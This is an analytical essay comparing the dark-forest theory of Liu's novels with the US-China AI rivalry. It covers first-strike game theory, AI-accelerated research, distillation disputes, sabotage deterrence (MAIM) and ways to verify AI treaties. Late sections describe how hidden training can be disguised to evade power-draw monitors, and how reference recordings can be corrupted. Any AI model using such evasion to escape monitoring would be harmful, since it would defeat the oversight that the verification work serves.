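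The values change if there is also a stranger who destroys the aggressive neighbour during the first step, whatever the civilisation does. The stranger then protects the civilisation if it held its fire and attacks it if it struck. Holding fire is now worth almost 2.8 steps and striking just over 1.9, so holding fire is better. The civilisation has seen nothing that rules out such a stranger, so it cannot *know* that striking is better, even against a neighbour that is certain to attack.

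It can still ask how likely strangers would have to be before this mattered. Dam proves that the course that is better without strangers stays better, whatever else the civilisation believes, as long as the probability that a stranger acts is no higher than

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1))

Here *m* is this course's lead when no stranger acts, *a* is the chance of surviving a step without an attack, and *n* is the number of steps after the first. Strangers could make another course better by at most *a*(*n* − 1). So the formula compares what the civilisation stands to gain if it is alone with its neighbour with what it could lose if it isn't. In the example, the threshold is 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

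If the chance that a stranger acts is 30 per cent, striking is still ahead by about 0.24 steps in the worst case (0.7 × 0.722 − 0.3 × 0.9). At 50 per cent, striking could be behind by 0.09 steps. The threshold at which striking could fall behind is lower over longer periods, but only if strangers might help.

| Steps after the first | Threshold if strangers may help or harm | Threshold if they never help |
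|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The 0.039 threshold, which seems to count heavily against striking first, depends on a stranger who could keep the civilisation almost perfectly safe and so might add nearly 180 steps to its survival. Striking can never gain it much more than eight, because a civilisation with a 10 per cent chance of dying in every quiet step won't last long even after it destroys its enemy. Without such a protector, the threshold stays at about 0.47 however long the period.

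The threshold also depends on distance. The figure of 0.398 for six later steps assumes that a stranger is close enough to respond immediately. If no response could arrive until the fifth of those steps, the threshold would be 0.768. In Dam's model, a civilisation might think its surroundings are very likely empty, but it can never be certain.

Above the threshold, *some* belief about the strangers favours another course, but this doesn't prove that restraint is better. A civilisation that expected strangers to attack anyone who looked weak could assign a high probability to strangers and still have good reason to strike. Dam recommends no course, and the theorem limits the case for cooperation nearly as much as the case for striking. With a partner that always returns cooperation, the threshold for cooperating is 0.459 over sixty later steps. If strangers never help, that figure rises to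 0.85, while the threshold for striking stays below one half unless strangers are too far away to respond at once.

A hunter might object that Dam has invented a stranger with just the habits that would make shooting a mistake. But a stranger who protects the peaceful and punishes attackers is plausible, since people pay police officers to do the same. The hunter would need a reason to think that such strangers are rarer than those who prey on the timid, and no fact about the neighbour can provide one.

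The theorem makes an exception for a civilisation that knows every other course would destroy it; suspecting that a neighbour might be deadly isn't enough. Luo Ji can't easily claim this exception, because his argument starts from the premise that no civilisation can know what others will do.

Dam also shows that drawing attention can sometimes help the shooter. Suppose a strong predator that can attack only once has located a civilisation. If the civilisation strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak predator, which attacks first and usually fails. The strong predator, now less sure that the civilisation will still be there, attacks elsewhere. In Dam's example, the civilisation survives for an expected 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing, even though it threatens neither predator. The presence of witnesses is therefore not always a reason for restraint,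 and Korhonen's argument requires witnesses who would punish the striker.

### What the case for striking needs

A second simulation by changkun comes much closer to Liu's forest, and changing its settings shows what keeps the killing going. Civilisations arise at different times and grow, and occasionally one becomes five times as capable in a single step. Each watches what happens to others to learn how dangerous it is to be found, then decides whether to hide or strike. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 per cent of those they found that were no more than a fifth of their own size, but only 1 per cent of those about their own size and none that were larger. Most new civilisations died before finding any others.

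Removing the hostile civilisations made almost no difference. The typical non-hostile civilisation struck 36 per cent of everything it found when some others were hostile, and 37 per cent when none were. This supports Liu's important point that killing can be widespread even when no civilisation is hostile.

It does depend on the attacker losing little by striking. In the main version, a civilisation lost one two-thousandth as much by striking as by going extinct. When changkun made that loss a hundred times larger, the share fell to 1 per cent. Making strikes easier for others to see cut it to 14 per cent, and removing the sudden leaps in technology cut it to 18 per cent. When all civilisations were equally capable and stayed that way, only the hostile ones struck first, and 87 per cent of newcomers survived their first hundred steps instead of 13 per cent. The percentages mean little, because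 changkun invented this universe and chose its settings. But the results for equals agree with the two-player game, in which equals have to worry about retaliation.

The case for striking therefore rests mainly on the attacker's safety. The strike must take little effort and be very likely to succeed, the victim must be unable to retaliate, and no witness can be both willing and able to punish the attacker. Doubt about a neighbour's intentions is a reason to consider striking, but it doesn't ensure that any of these conditions hold. Liu takes care to meet them in *Death's End*, where the alien who destroys the solar system is a junior worker on a distant ship who wipes out civilisations as a routine chore.

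## How closely does the AI rivalry resemble the forest?

No official in Washington or Beijing could wipe out the other country's AI laboratories as casually as that alien wipes out the solar system. But the dark forest depends on several conditions besides ease of attack, and in 2026 the AI rivalry seemed to start meeting some of them. AI was speeding up AI research, and each government was accusing the other of bad faith. Other conditions were missing or reversed.

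### Sudden progress

The obvious counterpart of Luo Ji's technological explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. By November 2026, outsiders had evidence from two American companies that something like it might have started.

The first was OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

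The bend in the graph could have more ordinary causes than self-improvement. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared near the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human work would bend the line in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A measure that missed those improvements could easily exaggerate how much progress has sped up since.

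The evidence from the second company, Anthropic, bears more directly on the question. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. But the pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 if the team includes models from other laboratories.

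Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and told prospective investors that it might soon reach that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says an intelligence explosion depends on three conditions. Better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even without more computing power for experiments, and the research has to improve AI enough to keep the loop accelerating. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first condition but only slightly for the second, since computing power could still become a bottleneck. He now considers an intelligence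 explosion more likely than before, though "far from inevitable".

So far the acceleration has appeared at companies that were already ahead. As in Riley's version of the theory, the country that is behind has more to fear.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched their scores. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. That count includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found that open models trailed by four months on average in the first part of 2026.

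A lag of three months is tiny compared with the centuries that separate Liu's civilisations. But if the leaders start to improve twice as fast, a rival that stays 93 days behind trails by twice as much progress. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The true gap could therefore be wider, or narrower if Chinese companies were holding back more than American ones.

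The closest thing to Luo Ji's version, in which a backward neighbour suddenly catches up, came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built for much less than its American competitors spent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. They had misjudged how close their rival was, but by Raschka's measure R1 was still 130 days behind the frontier when it came out.

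### Concealment

Everybody in the forest hides, and the weak have the most reason to. The AI rivalry differs in that the leading companies keep the most secrets, while Chinese companies a few months behind publish their models' weights.

Anthropic gave METR's team access but reserved the right to censor its report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason applies to Anthropic's American competitors as much as to Chinese ones. Much of the secrecy in AI is ordinary commercial secrecy, which would exist even if China had no AI laboratories.

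OpenAI's graph, however, included a model the company had not released. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

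Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and it did so four days later, only a month after the redacted report. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he is "responding in kind". One rival revealed something, survived, and got something back, and Luo Ji thinks this kind of exchange is impossible. Both companies are American, though, and a loss curve shows how fast a laboratory has progressed without revealing how.

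Chinese companies reveal much more about their finished products. American officials can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, but they can't learn from it what Moonshot is training now. The guest author in AI Frontiers counts open models as an advantage for American intelligence, but thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government and the state's freedom to watch its own citizens. The author also calls security at American laboratories shockingly lax. If the author is right, China may well know more about unreleased American models than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

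The same author imagines a government spreading false information to make its AI look less advanced, so that its rival won't sabotage it. That would be hiding in Liu's sense. But so far Chinese companies have had more to gain from making their AI look impressive.

### What each side reads into the other

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of systematically copying American AI (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the companies got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of proxies known as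 "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its scale and to the rules the companies broke. They add that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory, as Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry replied at greater length, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless but mainly argued that distillation is normal, saying that companies everywhere do it and that some American ones had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in computing power and data, threatened "resolute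 countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, and offered to discuss AI on equal terms.

The two governments disagree less about what happened than about what it means. The American agencies see millions of disguised requests as part of a campaign against US technological leadership, while the ministry sees them as commerce and the complaint about them as the real act of aggression. Security dilemmas usually work this way. The agencies' phrase about government awareness matters a lot, because knowing about a company's shortcut is very different from ordering it.

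She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?"), thinks events have refuted the accusation that Chinese models rely entirely on copying. After Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation, Chinese companies released no flagship models for about two months, and many people took the silence as a confession. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth in the world. The columnist calls this the most direct counterexample to the accusation. The release is reasonable evidence against relying entirely on copying, but it doesn't show that Moonshot had stopped distilling, because some distillation may have got past the defences, or the company may have collected the outputs it needed beforehand.

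If the agencies are right that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, the companies need American laboratories to keep releasing good models, whereas a hunter in Liu's forest gains nothing from leaving a neighbour alive.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, came closer to the reasoning of the forest. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article Chen published in September in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and warned that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws rapidly and in large numbers. This ability worried him even though he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

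But Western governments drew much the same conclusion from the same models. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier models could change cyberattack and defence within months. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. The group included two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A government could be uneasy about a tool that students can use this way without suspecting Washington of planning anything. Chen's first worry was about rumours at home, and he wrote that hostile forces were using AI to threaten China's political and ideological security.

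The AI rivalry's most striking resemblance to a chain of suspicion is how people on both sides explain away calls for caution. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) collects examples. "Psy-op" is short for "psychological operation", and people online now use it for almost any statement they think is insincere. Elon Musk applied it to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argued that the American campaign for a pause must be manufactured because China has no such campaign. President Trump said China was the only one happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

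Chinese commentators, meanwhile, suspected American motives. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down, the *Global Times* said it had a "hidden agenda" of holding back Chinese AI through technological barriers and regulation. Some Americans, by contrast, thought the same appeal for restraint served China.

An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV argued more specifically that American efforts to restrict dangerous capabilities abroad would not seem sincere until the US government subjected its own companies to real scrutiny. The account was still making an accusation, but it also named a step the United States could take in response.

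Siegel cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who observes that leaders may recognise conflicting views within their own country but tend to see a grand conspiracy when they look at the other. Liu's civilisations are too far apart to see each other's internal disagreements. Many Americans and Chinese overlook such disagreements in the other country even though they can read about them in the newspapers.

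Such accusations have not always prevented agreement. In October 1982, Siegel recalls, President Reagan alleged that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement for a nuclear freeze. The Soviet Union had helped fund some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee reported that Soviet agents had no significant influence on the movement. In 1987 Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

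### Neighbours who can answer back

The United States and China already know about each other, and their AI companies and products are publicly known. Neither country has to wonder whether there is another superpower it hasn't detected. This removes much of the uncertainty in Dam's model, where a civilisation can't rule out strangers who might punish or reward it. Other countries could still respond to an attack, but both sides can form a fairly good idea of who those countries are and what they might do.

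They also deal with each other constantly. The commerce ministry responded to the distillation advisory within days, with both a threat and an offer. Beijing can retaliate if Washington imposes sanctions, and either can relent if the other does. Unlike Luo Ji's civilisations, neither has to settle the question of trust with a single decision.

Even the dispute over distillation is between businesses and customers they don't want. Chinese developers buy subscriptions to American models, and American companies can download Chinese ones free. Trade does not make the two countries friendly, and each uses its control of important supplies to put pressure on the other. But a country that attacked the other's AI industry would also disrupt its own suppliers and markets. Luo Ji's theory leaves out this harm to the attacker because his civilisations have no dealings with each other.

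The stakes also differ. Liu's first axiom is about a civilisation's survival. The article in AI Frontiers calls a rival's superintelligence an "existential threat" to a state, but explains that this can mean a loss of power and all that follows from it, which is "not quite as bad as species death". Countries have recovered from losing power. Britain, France and Russia all lost empires in the twentieth century, and their populations survived.

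AI itself could be a greater danger than losing to a rival. Kaplan writes that people must not allow recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because it is uncertain how to align AI with human intentions. In September China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI guidance, which lists "loss of control" as a core risk. The guidance isn't binding, and Kaplan speaks for a company, not a government. Still, Kaplan and the regulator both point to the danger of an AI that nobody can control, which worries Prodan more than either country does.

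### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers will be able to hold each other back by threatening to attack rival AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Wang founded the data company Scale AI, and Schmidt is the former Google chairman whose hopes for friendly competition Ferguson dismissed in 2020.

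AI Frontiers sets out the reasoning in three steps. Superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, would probably let the only country that had it dominate the world. The great powers understand this and watch each other's progress. If one sees the other getting close, it will disable the project with a cyberattack or, if necessary, missiles. Since both can expect this, neither should try to build superintelligence on its own.

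Luo Ji's broadcast deterrence also works through fear, but he threatens revenge, since the broadcast can no longer save Earth once the Trisolarans have attacked. Under MAIM, a country would act before its rival had won, and it would gain something by acting. It could also start with a minor cyberattack, whereas the Swordholder can only choose whether to broadcast. These differences make the threat of sabotage more credible than the threat to broadcast. But sabotage is much easier to carry out by mistake, because a bid for superintelligence may look like any other large training run, while an invasion is unmistakable.

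The sophons' sabotage of human physics is a closer counterpart in the trilogy, and it shows how much information this kind of policy needs. No intelligence agency can spy as thoroughly as the sophons, and even they can't read the Wallfacers' thoughts.

The guest author in AI Frontiers bases an objection on this lack of information, citing four problems. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but these counts may be a poor measure of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware (the author's example is R1). Second, progress may come too quickly for anyone to detect it and respond in time. Third, it may be spread over many laboratories and sites. Fourth, spying could itself provoke a crisis, partly because an agent who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal the means of reaching it.

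With poor information, a government could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. In one hypothetical case, Chinese officials stockpile chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. Worse, each government may fear that the other is about to make such a mistake and, as in Schelling's burglar example, decide to attack first because it expects to be attacked.

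METR's study of Anthropic strengthens the objection. METR had Anthropic's permission, 11 weeks and a good deal of internal data, but could still give only a wide range for how much progress had accelerated. A foreign agency working from satellite photographs and stolen emails would probably do worse.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresaw part of this. They want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running a chatbot. If training becomes less centralised, they count on AI to help with verification. The guest author replies that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive too late.

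Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, asks how likely the whole arrangement is to work. He is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and he draws on the original paper, its critics, and a reply to them by Hendrycks and Khoja. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China does the sabotaging, though the logic would be the same with the roles reversed. He puts a probability on each of three claims, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true:

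1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will then carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working as described. On the same estimates, there is a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace. These are one researcher's estimates, and raising each by only ten points would lift the 25 per cent to 39.

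The case for the first claim is that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI automates AI research. But Delaney notes that even a superintelligent AI might struggle to disarm a nuclear power. A country can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of its warheads might survive an attempt to disable the rest. Influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they may not be frightened in time.

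On the second claim, Delaney thinks China could hardly rely on an American promise of good behaviour, because nothing would stop the United States from breaking it after winning. But China might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying. Critics also object that MAIM has no clear red line, since computing power and training runs grow gradually. One answer is that vague threats also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but it is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. Another is that a country can show where its line is by starting with small attacks and stopping to negotiate. Both answers are sensible, but the second relies on the victim interpreting an attack correctly, and frightened governments tend to be bad at that.

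Making MAIM work also requires some odd measures. Delaney's list includes building data centres in remote places and not pursuing the strongest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see a project and sabotage it without bombing anyone. In the forest, a civilisation dies if others see it, whereas under MAIM hiding a project invites an attack. American companies seem unlikely to accept weaker security for this purpose while their government accuses Chinese companies of copying their models.

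An attacker might hope to escape retaliation by staying anonymous. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromising at least 85 accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that reported it, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a source. The following month, however, the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a Chinese hacking group that had been operating since 2018. The hackers worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security. So hackers can sometimes hide for years, but they can't count on it. Both cases also involved espionage, whereas an attack that shut down the largest training run in the United States would have few plausible suspects.

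The Lowy Institute has published a bleaker argument, in which the danger comes from haste rather than sabotage. According to the article, artificial general intelligence offers so much to whoever gets it first that deterrence fails and the countries race. Each has a reason to launch an unsafe system just to prevent the other from launching first. The article's term for this is the "suicide region", where both governments know that the technology could ruin everyone but are more afraid of losing. On this argument, it is rational to ignore the risk because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets the prize.

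That last step is hasty, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, losing 2, mutual restraint 7 and a catastrophe 0. Assume also that each country is equally likely to win if both race, and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one races or both do.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
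|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back 7, race 8 | Hold back 1.6, race 4.8 |
| 50% | Hold back 7, race 5 | Hold back 1, race 3 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, a country should race whatever its rival does, as the article claims. When the risk is 50 per cent, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. This second situation is an assurance game, and it begins once the risk passes 30 per cent. A greater danger therefore makes restraint possible, provided that both governments believe the danger is that great. If one government thinks the risk is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 50, the first will race, and the second will expect this and race too.

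In September 2026, neither government spoke as if it considered the risk very high. Trump blamed opposition to AI on a conspiracy, and China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" when a reporter asked about Amodei's concerns.

The article concludes that the two countries can't rely on trust and must restructure the game. MAIM is an attempt to do so, because rushing to build an AI system is pointless if a rival will sabotage the project before it is done. But MAIM relies on threats, which are dangerous here because they depend on each country seeing clearly what the other is doing, and neither can.

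### Condition by condition

| Condition | In the novel | In the AI rivalry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at stake | The loser dies out | The loser gives up power; uncontrolled AI could kill both | Partly |
| Sudden progress | A weak civilisation can overtake a strong one | AI speeds up research, mostly for those already ahead | Partly |
| Concealment | Everyone hides | Leaders hold models back; Chinese companies publish weights | Weak |
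| Doubt about intentions | Nobody can resolve it in time | Strong, but each side can question the other and check some claims | Partly |
| Unknown neighbours | Any number, anywhere | Two rivals who know each other, and some hidden hackers | Absent |
| Nothing to gain from the other side | No trade or common danger | Trade, repeated dealings and a shared danger from AI | Absent |
| A safe first strike | Cheap, final and untraceable | Sabotage may only cause delay, and the victim has nuclear weapons | Absent |

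## What could each side check about the other's AI?

In October 2026 Eric Schmidt and Niall Ferguson, who had disagreed in 2020 about cooperating with China, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Lisa Klaassen of the University of Oxford. They think AI arms control could ease the rivalry, according to a Chinese digest, Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) ("A Former Google CEO and a Stanford Scholar Write Together"). Governments would limit models with dangerous hacking or biological design skills, though the digest adds that such limits would be hard to supervise.

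Supervision could let each government check what the other does without knowing its intentions, which no inspector can see. An agreement might only require that nobody train a certain kind of model, and training leaves evidence such as chips, electricity bills and engineers. Open inspections would also weaken the later links of the chain of suspicion, where each side worries about what the other believes. B would know what A's inspectors saw, so it would have less reason to fear that A secretly thinks B is cheating. A could learn the same facts by spying, but B would still have to guess what A had found.

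### What inspection does to an arms race

In the simplified arms race model, one country in ten would race whatever its rival did, and fear of those few spread until every country raced. Suppose that inspectors now have a 50 per cent chance of catching a racing country in time. If they catch it, the racing country gains nothing, and the country that held back can respond, which cuts its loss from 1 to 0.2.

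On average, racing against a rival that holds back now brings 0.05 instead of 0.1, before costs. Holding back while the rival races loses 0.6 on average, halfway between 1 and 0.2. If *q* is the probability that the rival will race, a country should race only if its cost is below

0.05(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q*

At first, only 5 per cent of countries race. Fear of them raises the chance that a country races to 7.75 per cent, then to about 9.3 and 10.1 per cent, before it levels off near 11 per cent. Even much weaker inspection makes a large difference.

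| Chance of catching a racer in time | Chance that a country ends up racing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1% |

Most of the improvement comes from warning the rival. If inspectors took away a caught racer's gain but were too late to help its rival, the rival's loss would stay at 1 and every country would still end up racing. If the warning cut the rival's average loss to 0.6 but racers kept their gains, 20 per cent would race.

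The model leaves out several difficulties. Its inspectors never accuse an innocent country, although a false alarm could start the race they are there to prevent. It assumes that a country caught racing will stop, but a real one might carry on openly. It also assumes that racers don't try to hide, and that inspections cost nothing and reveal no secrets. The 50 per cent figure is invented, because nobody knows how often today's methods would catch a determined government.

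### What inspectors could look at

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things inspectors must check: that developers did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to evade, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

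| Method | What it shows | Who must cooperate | How a cheat could evade it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns how many chips | Chip makers and buyers | Smuggling, or using old untracked chips | Usable now |
| Satellites | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Nobody | Small or disguised sites | Usable now |
| Electricity records | Heavy, steady consumption | Power companies | Private generators, or a factory as cover | Usable with access |
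| Power sensors on chips | Whether chips are training a model | Data centre operator | Disguised training, or corrupted reference recordings | Prototypes |
| Re-running parts of training | Whether declared training took place | AI developer | Faked records | Research on small models |
| Taps on data cables | What enters and leaves | Data centre operator | Carrying results out by hand | Designs and pilots |
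| Security features in chips | Which code and data a chip used | Chip designer and operator | Hacking or tampering | Needs research |
| Inspectors on site | Buildings and equipment | Host government | Hidden rooms or sites | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know | Employees, ideally also their government | A small, loyal team | Usable now |
| Intelligence agencies | Potentially anything | Nobody | Good counter-intelligence | In use already |

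### Finding the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. It leaves open how Washington and Beijing would each confirm that the other was doing this at home.

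Older chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to their owners. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million in China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The largest secret cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most. That would still be larger than leading AI projects in early 2025, which Baker and colleagues estimate used close to hundreds of thousands of chips.

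Some checks on where chips are could start soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video tours in which a remote auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go. It rates the method as relatively established and suggests that enforcing American export controls would provide practice for later international agreements. That practice would be useful, but Beijing may be reluctant to accept a method that began as a way of keeping chips out of China.

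Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, in which a classifier identified every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into a fairly small building, where a row of cooling towers looks out of place. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are ambiguous too, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

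These methods are far too coarse for some proposed rules. If a government deliberately hid its chips, the methods would not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would set the threshold for monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals.

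One suggested way to hide a data centre from satellites is to build it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model there. Baker and colleagues add that a government might need help from one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and somebody at the company might reveal the project.

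### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to find out what it is doing. Its operator might be training a forbidden model while claiming only to run finished ones for customers, which engineers call inference. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether they could distinguish training from inference by measuring a chip's electricity use. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly each time it updates the model's parameters.

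Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. The improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had no examples of the disguise in question. The fourth hid small updates among long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which gives inspectors more time to catch a side that uses them.

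*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what declared work looks like from a GPU's supply current and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in a day of recordings, with a median delay of three seconds.

But an operator could defeat this monitor by cheating while inspectors made their reference recordings. When about 90 seconds of training was added to the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

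Both experiments used just one chip. Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to establish a rate, but if one alarm per 8.8 hours were typical, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead examines the electricity use of a whole data centre, so far using simulated data.

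Inspectors could also check a developer's records by repeating some of its work. The developer would hand over its code, data and intermediate results, and the inspectors would re-run a few randomly chosen parts on computers they trusted. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

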